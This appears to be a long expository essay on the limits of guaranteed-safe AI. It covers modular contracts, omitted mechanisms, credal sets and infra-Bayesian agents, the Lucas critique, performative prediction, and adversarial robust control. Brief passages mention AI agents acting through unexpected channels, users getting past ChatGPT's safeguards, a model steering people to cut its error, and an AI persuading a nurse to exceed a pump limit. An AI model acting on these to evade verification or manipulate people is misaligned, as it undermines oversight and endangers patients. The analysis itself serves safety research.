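Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI can reasonably reply to the 10ᵈ calculation that nobody has to bound the whole world at once. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building world models from modules and splitting the safety proof into a separate obligation for each component. ARIA's programme takes the same approach. If a system with 20 variables consists of ten modules, each with two variables of its own and one input, then each module needs 10³ samples, for a total of 10,000 instead of 10²⁰.

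Capucci and Myers (2026), funded by ARIA, work out the logic in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each module has a contract consisting of an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. To certify a module, an engineer proves that it stays in its safe states as long as the assumption holds, and that its outputs meet the guarantee whenever it is in a safe state. The engineer must also certify the wiring by proving that the modules' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply every module's own assumption. If all the proofs succeed, the whole system is safe. Capucci and Myers leave practical implementation to future work.

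The carriage's parts list was already an argument of this kind, because each delay on it holds only under certain conditions, such as a network without other traffic. Each delay figure is an error bound and needs a source, as T did. If a system has 100 such interfaces and the total doubt may not exceed 1 per cent, each interface can contribute at most 0.01 per cent on average.

Feedback between modules makes the requirement stricter. Suppose each of two modules keeps its output below 1 plus g times the other's output. If g = 0.5, both can guarantee an output below 2, because 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The smallest workable limit rises to 10 if g = 0.9 and to 20 if g = 0.95. If g is 1 or more, no finite limit works. An error of about 5 per cent in measuring g can therefore double the required limit, and a slightly larger error can make the contracts impossible. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee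 Contracts* (2025) gives an algorithm that adjusts the guarantees of two coupled subsystems in turn until they are consistent. The algorithm takes both subsystems' equations as given, so it cannot correct a wrong g.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that many AI components lack formal specifications that could serve as contracts, and they point to techniques that infer contracts automatically. A contract inferred from data is open to the same doubts as any other bound obtained from data.

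Modules also don't reduce the number of samples needed when every variable affects every other. If each of 20 variables depends on the other 19, a module for one variable has 19 inputs, and bounding it takes 10²⁰ samples again. Engineers avoid this in machines by using standard connectors and separate circuits. Hospitals and economies did not develop that way, so modellers who divide them into modules have to justify every influence they leave out.

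Even a machine's wiring diagram can omit a connection. Suppose the carriage's motor and computer share a power supply. When the motor accelerates hard, the voltage drops and the computer slows down, so a command that normally takes 30 ms takes 90 ms. Both parts pass their own tests and every proof about the contracts is correct, but the proofs don't cover this delay because no contract mentions voltage and the diagram doesn't show the connection.

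Contracts have nevertheless worked in demanding conditions. Ammann cites a programme by the American defence research agency DARPA in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Software suits the method because its designers can restrict which parts communicate. Ammann adds that the effort needed for proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size, and those running the programme hope that AI will change this.

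Engineers can search for connections missing from the model by disturbing several modules at once and watching the rest. Twenty modules form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 15,504 groups of five, and each group needs testing at more than one setting. Engineers can realistically test all the pairs, but they need some other reason, such as separate power supplies or a physical barrier, to rule out interactions among larger groups.

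## Checking for events the model leaves out

The carriage's wiring diagram left out the shared power supply, but the supply's only effect was to increase the total delay from 100 to 160 ms. A designer who had set T = 0.2 s out of general caution would still have a valid guarantee. Other omissions have effects that no value of T can represent.

### Errors of size and errors of kind

An error of size is a wrong value for something the model represents, and a norm bound can describe it. An error of kind is the omission of a variable, mechanism or channel of influence from the model.

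Suppose a hospital gives patients 500 mg of an antibiotic every eight hours. Each dose raises the concentration in the blood by 25 mg per litre, and the concentration then halves every h hours. After many doses, the peak settles at 25/(1 − 2^(−8/h)) mg per litre. The nominal model has h = 4, which gives a peak of 33. The uncertainty set allows any h from 2 to 8, which gives a peak of at most 50. The toxic limit is 60, so the hospital can prove that the dose is safe for every patient in the set.

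A patient with weak kidneys might have h = 16 and reach a peak of 85. The hospital can cover this patient by widening the set and cutting the dose to 350 mg. The model doesn't need a separate term for kidney function, because the kidneys affect the concentration only through h.

But a patient who is allergic to the drug may go into shock after the first dose, even if the drug's concentration is far below the toxic limit. Widening the range of h to between 1 and 100 hours would lower the permitted dose further, but it would not protect this patient, because every model in the wider set still tracks only the drug's concentration over time and leaves out the immune system.

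| What is wrong with the model | Antibiotic example | Does widening the range of h help? |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong value | The drug's half-life is 7 hours, not 4 | Yes, if the range includes 7 |
| A missing mechanism that acts through a modelled quantity | Weak kidneys lengthen the half-life | Yes, but the dose has to be lower |
| A missing mechanism with its own route to harm | The patient is allergic | No, the model needs a new variable |
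| A missing channel to the outside | The treatment breeds resistant bacteria, which infect the next patient | No, the model needs the other patients |

When a model leaves out a kind of event, the safety specification usually leaves it out too. If the model contains only a drug's concentration, the specification can only limit that concentration, and a patient in allergic shock at 20 mg per litre satisfies it. A developer should therefore list the possible harms before looking at the model's variables, and then check whether the model can represent each way each harm could happen.

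### Dickson's objections and the replies

In his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world are unachievable in the near term. Formal verification proves properties of symbols, such as a program's code, not of the physical world itself.

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that internal flaws would not make the onboard software fail. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50 per cent to about 40.

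Dickson also argues that the most feared harms are too complex to model. To predict whether a new virus is dangerous, he says, one would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of simulated time for one very simple cell, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. No one could measure the starting state of such a body simulation either. Scientists needed years to map about a millionth of one human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

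Defenders reply that the proposals concern narrower properties than the ones Dickson attacks. Preventing a DNA synthesiser from making listed pathogens requires a list and a way to compare sequences, not a simulated body. Dalrymple and colleagues mention similarly limited goals, such as remote kill switches and hardware that works only in permitted places. But Dickson's objection applies in full to another of their examples, a specification that rejects any sequence that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health.

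Some proponents add that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easier to verify. This doesn't help engineers model the system's surroundings. To prove that a program never damages any other computer, an engineer would need a model of every computer it might contact, including faults that nobody has found.

Another reply relies on physics. Dalrymple and colleagues believe that current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, so a specification can require the system to stay within them. They may be right, and allergies presumably follow from the laws of physics. But nobody calculates an immune response from elementary particles. Modellers have to simplify, and they can leave out a mechanism whenever they do.

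*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Ammann, a co-author of the position paper, contains the best reply to Dickson. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. If a guarantee needs only such limits, the developer does not need complete data on the starting state. For the virus, Ammann proposes checking each protein it codes for against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair can let the virus enter a cell, it cannot infect a human. Because this check over-approximates the danger, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

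This answers Dickson's claim that prediction requires simulating a whole body, and it replaces an impossible calculation with a very hard one. But it can still contain an error of kind. The check assumes that every route into a cell depends on one of the listed pairs, a biological claim that it cannot test. It also covers only human infection, so a virus that destroys wheat could pass.

Ammann's other example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulator that uses three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber of the bat. The simulator was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But Ammann acknowledges that the approximation has no certified error bound, so the robot is evidence that such models can be useful, not that they can support guarantees.

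The carriage's bound ωT is an over-approximation that is sound and still excludes something, provided that T is right. One critic of Ammann's post was therefore too sweeping in calling it "risible" to claim that anyone can produce such over-approximations. Another commenter raised a harder challenge by asking how anyone would over-approximate human psychology. A set of everything a person could physically do is sound, but it includes a nurse deliberately giving ten times the dose, and no prescribing system is safe against that. Any smaller set depends on a judgement about what people will not do.

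### Moving the problem into the world model

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects to the architecture of guaranteed-safe AI itself. He says "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather developers spent that time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not happen. He also points out that researchers recently found RNA structures of unknown function in the human gut. A model of which DNA is safe for humans could not have included them before then.

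Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered the similar objection that the world is too complex to model, partly by noting that a world model can include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee is weaker where the model is less reliable. This works for errors in the size of an effect and for mechanisms that someone has thought of but is unsure about. The hospital can give each patient a 1 per cent chance of an allergy, but it can only account for a reaction no one has imagined by adding a catch-all term whose size it has to guess.

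A system can sometimes act reliably without an accurate model, by measuring its results and correcting its errors. Engineers use feedback for this reason. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without any model of the weather. So the argument that accurate world models must be possible if an AI system can reliably carry out dangerous plans does not hold.

Even when a planner needs accurate predictions, it needs them only for its own plan, and it can choose a plan with predictable results. But a guarantee has to cover every situation the AI system may enter. The argument also leaves out harm through incompetence, since an AI system can prescribe penicillin to an allergic patient without modelling anything accurately.

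A weaker conclusion does follow. If an AI system reliably carries out plans in some domain, it has found regularities there, and developers could perhaps learn them too. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that the rules of chess are simpler than a policy that plays chess well. A world model might therefore be easier to write and inspect than the AI system's own policy. But chess leaves no room for an error of kind, because people wrote its rules and nothing outside them affects the game. Developers have no such complete set of rules for a hospital ward.

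Their reply that every safety method rests on assumptions is a fair answer to Hatfield-Dodds, because a list of threats can omit an allergy as easily as a world model can. But a threat model usually leads to a list of precautions, whereas a verifier may report that the probability of harm is below one in a million. An omitted mechanism can make that number wrong by a factor of thousands.

### Credal sets and an interval of probabilities

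A world model can represent Knightian uncertainty with a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The uncertainty is Knightian because nobody assigns weights to the distributions.

Suppose the hospital must choose between two other antibiotics. Drug A cures 95 per cent of patients with ordinary bacteria but only 40 per cent of those with a resistant strain. Drug B cures 80 per cent of each group. The hospital knows only that the probability q of a resistant strain lies between 0.1 and 0.4. With drug A, the chance of a cure is 0.95(1 − q) + 0.40q = 0.95 − 0.55q.

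| Probability of a resistant strain | Cured by drug A | Cured by drug B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 89.5% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 80% |
| 0.40 | 73.0% | 80% |

A doctor who settles on the midpoint, 0.25, chooses drug A. The usual rule for credal sets is maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case. The chance of a cure is at worst 73 per cent with drug A and 80 per cent with drug B, so the rule selects drug B, which guarantees an 80 per cent chance for every q in the interval.

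The two drugs are equally good when q is about 0.27. If the hospital had stated an interval from 0.1 to 0.25, the same rule would have selected drug A. The decision therefore depends on the upper end of the interval, which must come from laboratory records or some other outside source. If drug B can cause a fatal reaction that neither cure rate reflects, the comparison omits that risk whatever the value of q.

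### How infra-Bayesian agents learn

Infra-Bayesianism extends this approach to agents that learn. AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, describes it as a framework that Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, partly for agents whose true environment is not among the hypotheses they can consider. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls this problem non-realizability. The Bayesian harm bound also fails here, as it did when the oracle's list of possible delays omitted the real one.

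In ordinary Bayesian learning, each hypothesis describes the environment completely, but infra-Bayesian hypotheses can be partial. Matolcsi explains in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* that each infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a law that fixes some regularities and leaves the rest open. For example, the law might be that a hot stove always burns the hand that touches it. The agent prepares for the worst behaviour the law permits, as if an adversary controlled everything else.

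Matolcsi gives an example of how a law that describes only part of a series can still give a useful limit. In a long series of outcomes, outcome number n is good if n is divisible by a square such as 4, 9 or 25, and bad otherwise. An agent limited to simple laws cannot represent this whole pattern, but it can represent the law that every fourth and every ninth outcome is good, with the others left open. That law allows at most two thirds of the outcomes to be bad, and the true share is about 61 per cent.

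For repeated choices among a few actions, the proof that such an agent learns is short. The agent mostly takes the action with the lowest average loss so far, and it tries the others more and more rarely but never stops trying them. If the true law limits the expected loss from some action to m, the agent's average loss from that action eventually falls to about m or less, so any action it prefers in the long run must do at least as well. The agent doesn't need to know in advance which law holds, but one of its laws must be true and must limit the loss tightly enough to be useful.

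Matolcsi judges the general guarantees so far to be "pretty weak". One reason is that they only limit an agent's losses relative to the worst case the law allows. If the actual environment is much better than that, the agent can take foolish actions, such as touching the stove, and still satisfy the theorem. A more serious limitation for safety is that the theorems exclude traps, which are actions with irrevocable consequences, and the harms that safety guarantees are meant to prevent are often irrevocable. If one of two buttons leads to lasting disaster, an agent cannot learn by trial which one it is. Neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good answer to this problem.

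### The 2026 experiment

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents the first proof-of-concept implementation of such an agent. The tests are very small. Most are two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, or arms, and only what it has learned carries over from one round to the next. When the researchers gave the agent a single distribution instead of a set of them, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

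In one test, the first arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process could change both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents that were certain each arm's probability was at a particular end of its range. The comparison is weak because, as the researchers acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

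The most informative test adds a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. Nothing else happens in a safe world, but in a risky world the agent also sometimes loses 1,000 when it pulls the better arm. The reported losses correspond to a 1 per cent chance of this disaster per pull and runs of 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents did. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for the true world.

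| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a disaster | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, believes 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, believes 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, believes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian agent with the correct prior and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Its caution lowered its reward in mostly safe worlds, where it usually earned about 30 of a possible 70. If only 1 per cent of worlds are risky and the Bayesian agent knows this, its average regret is about 6, by a rough calculation from the medians, compared with 39 for the infra-Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian approach is worth the extra regret when nobody can defend the 1 per cent figure.

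The researchers also note that their implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses and finite outcomes, and that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps. They leave decisions that unfold over several steps to future work, so the experiment is far from a world model of a hospital.

### Whether a credal set replaces the prior bound

In the trap test, both agents' models included risky worlds and how bad a disaster would be, but the misinformed Bayesian agent gave those worlds too low a probability. The experiment therefore shows that a credal set can protect against a wrong probability, but it doesn't show what happens when the model leaves out the mechanism that causes the disaster.

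Suppose the agent's set contains only safe worlds, in which every reward is 0 or 1. To be cautious, the designer widens the range for both payout probabilities to the full interval from 0 to 1. The worst case is then 0 for both arms, so the agent is indifferent and chooses at random. In a risky world, it would pull the trapped arm about 50 times in 100, with a 40 per cent chance of at least one disaster. Even the widest possible intervals leave the loss of 1,000 out of the set, because they change only the probabilities of the rewards 0 and 1.

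With a credal set, the prior bound thus becomes a choice of set. This assumption can be much weaker, since it requires neither an exact probability nor a complete model. But the guarantee still depends on the real distribution being in the set, or on the real world obeying one of the agent's laws. *Linear infra-Bayesian bandits* gives a regret bound for the worst case over a class of hypotheses, and someone has to choose that class first. Similarly, according to *Beyond Confidence Regions*, the set of plausible transition probabilities in a robust Markov decision process determines both the quality and the robustness of the resulting policy.

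A developer can try to cover events nobody has imagined by adding a catch-all to the uncertainty set. The set then contains every distribution (1 − q)P + qR, where P is the model's prediction, q is now the weight of the catch-all, and R may be any distribution, including one over events that nobody has listed. If harm has probability p under P, its worst-case probability in this set is p(1 − q) + q. This is the formula for the written guarantee, with q replacing d, the probability that the real system lies outside the uncertainty set. The catch-all covers errors of kind, but only if someone can justify the value of q.

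A catch-all also does not help the AI system choose between actions. Suppose the model gives one action a 0.1 per cent chance of harm and another 0.2 per cent. With q = 0.01, the worst cases become about 1.1 and 1.2 per cent, and the ranking stays the same. In the trap test, a catch-all would lower the value of both arms equally, so the agent would still prefer the trapped one. The stated risk now allows for events outside the model, but the system avoids a particular danger only if someone has put that danger in the model.

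Hatfield-Dodds recommends threat modelling to find such dangers. Ammann suggests using AI systems to collect hypotheses from the scientific literature and to search for surprising consequences of a model, so that human experts can spot gaps. Incident reports from similar systems can also reveal omissions. None of these methods puts an upper limit on how many omissions remain, so q has to be estimated from something else, such as the record of earlier models. If a hospital has used 40 dosing models and later found that 2 of them lacked a cause of serious harm, 0.05 is a reasonable starting value of q for the next one. This may well be too low, because some of the other 38 may have omissions the hospital has not yet found.

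## Checking for people and AI systems that exploit or react to the model

Past errors are a much weaker guide to future ones when people or AI systems can respond to a model or search for its errors. A patient's allergy does not depend on what a hospital's dosing model predicts, so the errors of earlier models are some guide to those of the next. But a patient who wants more painkillers may learn which symptoms raise the recommended dose and report those. Robust control solves part of this problem, because its proofs allow for a hostile disturbance.

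### The disturbance as an opponent

Suppose the carriage is at its target when something starts to push it, and let w be the speed that the push adds. Ignoring the delay, the carriage's distance e from the target changes at the rate w − ke. If w never exceeds 1 m/s and k is 10, the carriage stays within 0.1 m of the target, because at that distance the controller's correction is 1 m/s, which cancels the strongest push. This holds whether w comes from the wind or from a person who watches the carriage and knows exactly how the controller works.

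In *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems* (1991), Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard treat robust design as a game. One player chooses the control signal to keep an error z small, and the other chooses a disturbance w to make it large. The second player's score is

∫ (|z|² − γ²|w|²) dt,

so this player gains from the error but pays γ² for each unit of energy in the disturbance. If the first player can keep the score at or below zero when the system starts at rest, the energy of the error is at most γ² times the energy of the disturbance. With γ = 2, a disturbance with an energy of 9 can cause an error with an energy of at most 36, however cleverly the opponent times it.

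The designer has to specify in advance how strong the opponent is and where they can intervene. Someone who pushes at 3 m/s can move the carriage 0.3 m. Someone who shifts the position sensor by half a metre moves the carriage half a metre without pushing it. The calculation above has no variable for a false reading, and the designer can add one only if they anticipate that kind of interference.

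Unlike wind, which does not get stronger because a controller resists it, attackers can respond to defenses by buying better tools, recruiting help and looking for an entrance that the model omits. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that attackers hacked through the physical properties of the underlying hardware. AI agents have also acted through channels their developers did not expect, as the evaluator METR reported in August 2026.

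### How people react to a new policy

The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that a model can forecast an economy well and still be useless for choosing a policy. Such a model describes how people behave under the present policy, but a new policy changes what they expect and therefore how they behave. Lucas therefore wrote the model's parameters as a function θ(λ), where λ describes the policy. His objection applies even if economists have estimated the present parameters perfectly, because the true parameters change with the policy.

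One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Suppliers who see their own prices rise cannot tell at once whether demand for their product has grown or all prices have gone up, so they produce a little more. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a per cent, and people expect 2 per cent inflation. In the records, output will be 1 per cent above trend in years with 4 per cent inflation. If the government then raises inflation to 4 per cent permanently, people come to expect it, and output returns to trend.

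In robust control's terms, the uncertainty set was correct under the old controller, but the new controller moved the plant outside it. This can also happen with machines, as when the carriage's hard acceleration slows its own computer. But people change their behavior in response to a controller more readily, and they may keep adapting for years.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. Its developer may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. They point out that this conclusion may no longer hold if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and become more aggressive around them. If a car always brakes when somebody cuts in, drivers may even learn that cutting in is safe, so a more cautious policy could provoke a stronger reaction.

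Lucas recommended that governments follow fixed rules that the public understands, because people's responses are predictable only when they and the forecaster expect the same future. This is good advice for dealing with suppliers or ordinary drivers, but an attacker who knows the rule can use it to plan an attack.

### How large the reaction is

Economists disagree about how much the Lucas critique matters in practice. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, simulated an economy in which people look ahead, and changed the central bank's rule by about as much as the US Federal Reserve had changed its own in recent decades. He then fitted a conventional model, with no explicit expectations, to the simulated data, and its parameters changed very little. Either small policy changes or a weak response to them can produce this result, and he found that both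 contributed.

The response was larger when Rudebusch made people extremely forward-looking in a simpler theoretical model. One coefficient then varied by 0.28 across three policy rules, and by 0.42 when he doubled the economy's sensitivity to interest rates. He also cites a study by Lindé that found significant shifts, though he considers its model less realistic. He is right that the size of the reaction is an empirical question. But he could study it because the Federal Reserve had already changed its policy several times, and the developer of a new kind of AI system has no comparable record of past changes to study.

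Control engineers have proposed using invalidation to deal with the problem. In *Semi-Blind Robust Identification/Model (In)Validation with Applications to Macro-Economic Modelling*, Ma, Yilmaz and colleagues (2005) fitted a model of US inflation to 21 quarters of data from 1961 to 1966. When they used it to predict the next 149 quarters, its largest error was 3.37 percentage points, compared with 3.75 for a standard model fitted to 142 quarters. They suggest that invalidation answers Lucas's critique because it can show when a model no longer fits.

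This check is useful but works only after behaviour has changed. The good forecasts do not refute Lucas, because they used recent inflation as an input and he readily accepted that economic models were good at short-term forecasting. Ma and colleagues note that their error bounds hold only if the prior information is correct.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), families buy books because a model predicts pupils' success partly from the number of books at home. A prediction about people has such effects only if someone sees it or acts on it, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in holding that they occur whenever a prediction concerns people. But an AI system that makes decisions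 acts on its own predictions, so they can change outcomes.

The main tool in this field is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. In a small example adapted from one by Perdomo and colleagues, half the visitors to a video platform are football fans. Without the platform's influence, 70 per cent of fans and 30 per cent of the others would watch a football video. The platform displays the video more prominently to visitors who seem likely to watch it. Each percentage point by which its prediction for fans exceeds 50 per cent raises their viewing rate by 0.2 points, and each point by which its prediction for the others falls below 50 per cent lowers theirs by the same amount.

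A model trained on the old data predicts 70 per cent for fans, but 74 per cent of them then watch. After retraining, the model predicts 74 per cent, and 74.8 per cent watch. Further rounds converge on 75 per cent, where the prediction matches the outcome. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

Even so, another model has a smaller average squared error than the stable model's 0.1875. If the platform predicts 83.3 per cent for fans, 76.7 per cent of them watch, and the error falls to 0.1833. The predicted rate is less accurate, but it pushes fans towards watching and the others away from it, which makes individual visitors easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this steering, as distinct from learning. A developer who trains a system to minimise its error after deployment may therefore be training it to change people.

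To guarantee anything about a new model before deploying it, the developer needs a limit on how much the data distribution D(θ) can change with the model's parameters θ. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most s times the distance between θ and θ′. They measure the distance between distributions by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. If the current model has parameters φ, the distribution after deploying θ must then lie within s × |θ − φ| of the current one. This gives an uncertainty set whose radius grows with the size of the change to the model, which is a good reason to change a deployed system in small steps.

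But s is a slope limit, and observing a few deployed models can't establish an upper bound on it, just as the thermometers couldn't establish one for the pipe. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the developer generally does not know the map. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes that these effects make it hard to predict outcomes under future models from historical data.

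Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if s is less than a/b, where a measures how sharply the training loss curves and b how strongly a change in the data shifts its slope. If s is larger, retraining may never converge. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it and generally give no information about how another model would perform. They also note that the basic theory assumes the same model always produces the same data. Drivers who gradually get used to autonomous cars violate this assumption.

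### Searching for plans also finds the model's errors

A world model can fail because the AI system compares many plans, even if no one reacts to the model. Suppose a delivery robot predicts how closely each of its possible routes will pass a person, and a safety rule requires a predicted clearance of at least 40 cm. The prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 cm. Suppose also that every route would hit the person, so the true clearance is always zero.

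| Routes compared | Average of the most favourable error | Best predicted clearance, on average | Chance that some route passes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard deviations | 0 cm | 0.003% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 25 cm | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 39 cm | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 49 cm | Over 99.9% |

The model is equally accurate in every row. Testing it on randomly chosen routes would show an average error of zero and would almost never produce a false pass. But the robot takes the route with the largest predicted clearance, which in this example is always the one with the largest error.

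The winning route's error is usually smaller in real cases. If the true clearances vary as much as the errors do, part of that route's advantage is real, and the average error of the winner among a million routes falls to about 3.4 standard deviations. Similar routes also tend to share their errors, so a million of them may give the robot far fewer independent chances to find a large error.

Rare large errors make the problem worse. Suppose the model overstates the clearance by 10 m for one route in 100,000. This raises the average error by only 0.1 mm, and a test of 1,000 random routes would miss the error 99 per cent of the time. A search of a million routes would find about ten of them, and the robot would take one. A claim about average error therefore does not protect a system that optimises. In Ross and Bagnell's bound, the mismatch ratio c would be 100,000 here.

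A true uniform bound holds however long the robot searches. If the error is at most 30 cm for every possible route, any route with a predicted clearance of 40 cm has a real clearance of at least 10 cm. Normally distributed errors have no such limit, so the developer would have to settle for a high-probability bound that covers all the routes at once. For 99 per cent confidence, a single route needs a margin of 23 cm, while a million routes need 56 cm. The larger margin also requires knowing how often one-in-100-million errors occur. By the rule of three, learning this by testing alone would take about 300 million trials without an error that large.

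An easier precaution is to check the chosen route with a second model whose errors are independent of the first. The second model's ordinary error rate then applies, because the robot's choice did not favor routes that this model misjudges. This protection weakens if both models learned from the same data, or if the robot keeps submitting routes until one passes both checks.

Attackers deliberately search for errors. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They describe a similar effect on safety specifications, where a measurable substitute for harm may track real harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

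### The economists' version of robust control

Hansen and Sargent, in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, present robust control as a tool for a decision maker who distrusts a model. The decision maker keeps one approximating model, which corresponds to the nominal model, and looks for decisions that work well for all the models around it. Economists limit how far away those models can be with relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of the data's probability under the alternative model to its probability under the approximating model, assuming that the alternative is true.

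The opponent is again a disturbance, but it now changes probabilities. *State distributions and minimum relative entropy noise sequences in uncertain stochastic systems* (2012) describes relative entropy as a resource that a "noise player" uses to drive a system away from its nominal behaviour. The amount available determines how cautious the decision maker has to be.

Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, set this budget with a statistical test. They calculate the worst-case model for a given budget, then ask how often a likelihood-ratio test between that model and the approximating model would mistake one for the other, given a data record of the available length. If mistakes would be rare, past data already count against the worst-case model and the budget is too large. If they would be common, the decision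 maker has reason to worry about that model.

Suppose a developer has recorded how closely human drivers cut in front of autonomous cars. The daily averages vary independently around 10 m, with a standard deviation of 1 m. With N days of data and a shift of g standard deviations in the average, the test picks the wrong model with probability Φ(−g√N/2), where Φ is the normal distribution function. If the developer sets this probability at 10 per cent, 100 days of data give g = 0.26. The set then includes models in which drivers cut in at an average of 9.74 m, but not 9 m.

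This is much better than choosing a radius by intuition. It ties the radius to real observations and identifies errors that noise could have hidden in the model. Anderson and colleagues had such errors in mind. Their decision maker expects that getting enough data to remove them will take so long that it makes sense to treat them as permanent.

The calibration provides very little information about future strategic behaviour, which is the subject of Lucas's objection, because the method bounds only the error in describing past behaviour. If drivers later learn to cut in at 7 m, the shift is 3 standard deviations, and its relative entropy per day is about 140 times the budget. Collecting more data beforehand makes this worse. With 10,000 days of records, the permitted shift falls to 2.6 cm, although the extra records contain no information about how drivers will react to a policy they have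 not yet met.

An actor who waits for an opportunity is even harder to cover. A driver, or an AI system, might behave exactly as the approximating model predicts until a condition arises that never occurred in the records. No test on those records, however long, can distinguish this actor from a harmless one better than a coin toss would. A set that includes everything past data cannot rule out must therefore include every possible behaviour under the new condition. The calibration avoids this only by assuming that future deviations resemble deviations that could already have affected the data.

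Hansen and Sargent's later paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* separates ambiguity, which is doubt about how much weight to give each of several known models, from misspecification, which is doubt about unknown flaws in the models themselves. A developer who suspects that drivers will become aggressive can add a model in which they do and leave its probability open. Reactions nobody has thought of still fall under misspecification, and past data can't determine how large they will be.

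### Allowing every behaviour in a class

Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI can avoid predicting people's strategies by using the nondeterministic models that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, which list what each person might do without giving probabilities. If the list is complete, the proof holds even when people adapt, conspire or study the system for weaknesses, because it doesn't depend on their motives.

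Suppose an autonomous car is following another car, both at 20 m/s. The rear car starts braking half a second after the car ahead does, and slows by 6 m/s every second. The gap it needs depends on what the car ahead may do.

| Permitted behaviour of other cars | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 10 m |
| The car ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s² | About 18 m |
| The car ahead stops instantly, for example by hitting a wall | About 43 m |
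| Another car may cut in at any distance and brake | No gap is enough |

The limit of 8 m/s² can come from the grip of tyres on a dry road, which no driver can change by learning how autonomous cars behave. A rule that nobody cuts in closer than 10 m would have to come from observing drivers' habits, which may change in response to the car. A nondeterministic model is therefore strongest when its limits come from physics or from barriers that people cannot easily remove. If the limits come from habit, the developer still needs to bound how much people's behaviour could change in response to the system.

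The last row shows why this reply does not always lead to a useful guarantee. A developer can weaken the claim, for example to "the car never causes a collision as long as nobody cuts in closer than 10 m". The weaker claim accurately reflects what the proof covers, but passengers may reasonably want more.

The developer can treat the AI system the same way. If an infusion pump's hardware can't deliver more than 4 mg an hour, the verifier can allow the AI system to request any dose at any time, and the highest dose the patient receives won't depend on what the system has learned or intends. The proof then needs the claim that the pump's limit holds, which engineers can test, and the claim that the AI system has no other way to affect the dose. The second claim is harder to defend, because an AI system that can also send messages might persuade a nurse to give an extra injection.

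### Limiting what an opponent can compute

Cryptographers have proved useful guarantees against opponents who choose their own strategy. They assume that the attacker can do anything within a fixed number of computing steps, then prove that any successful attack within that limit would also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is too hard. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every possible 128-bit key.

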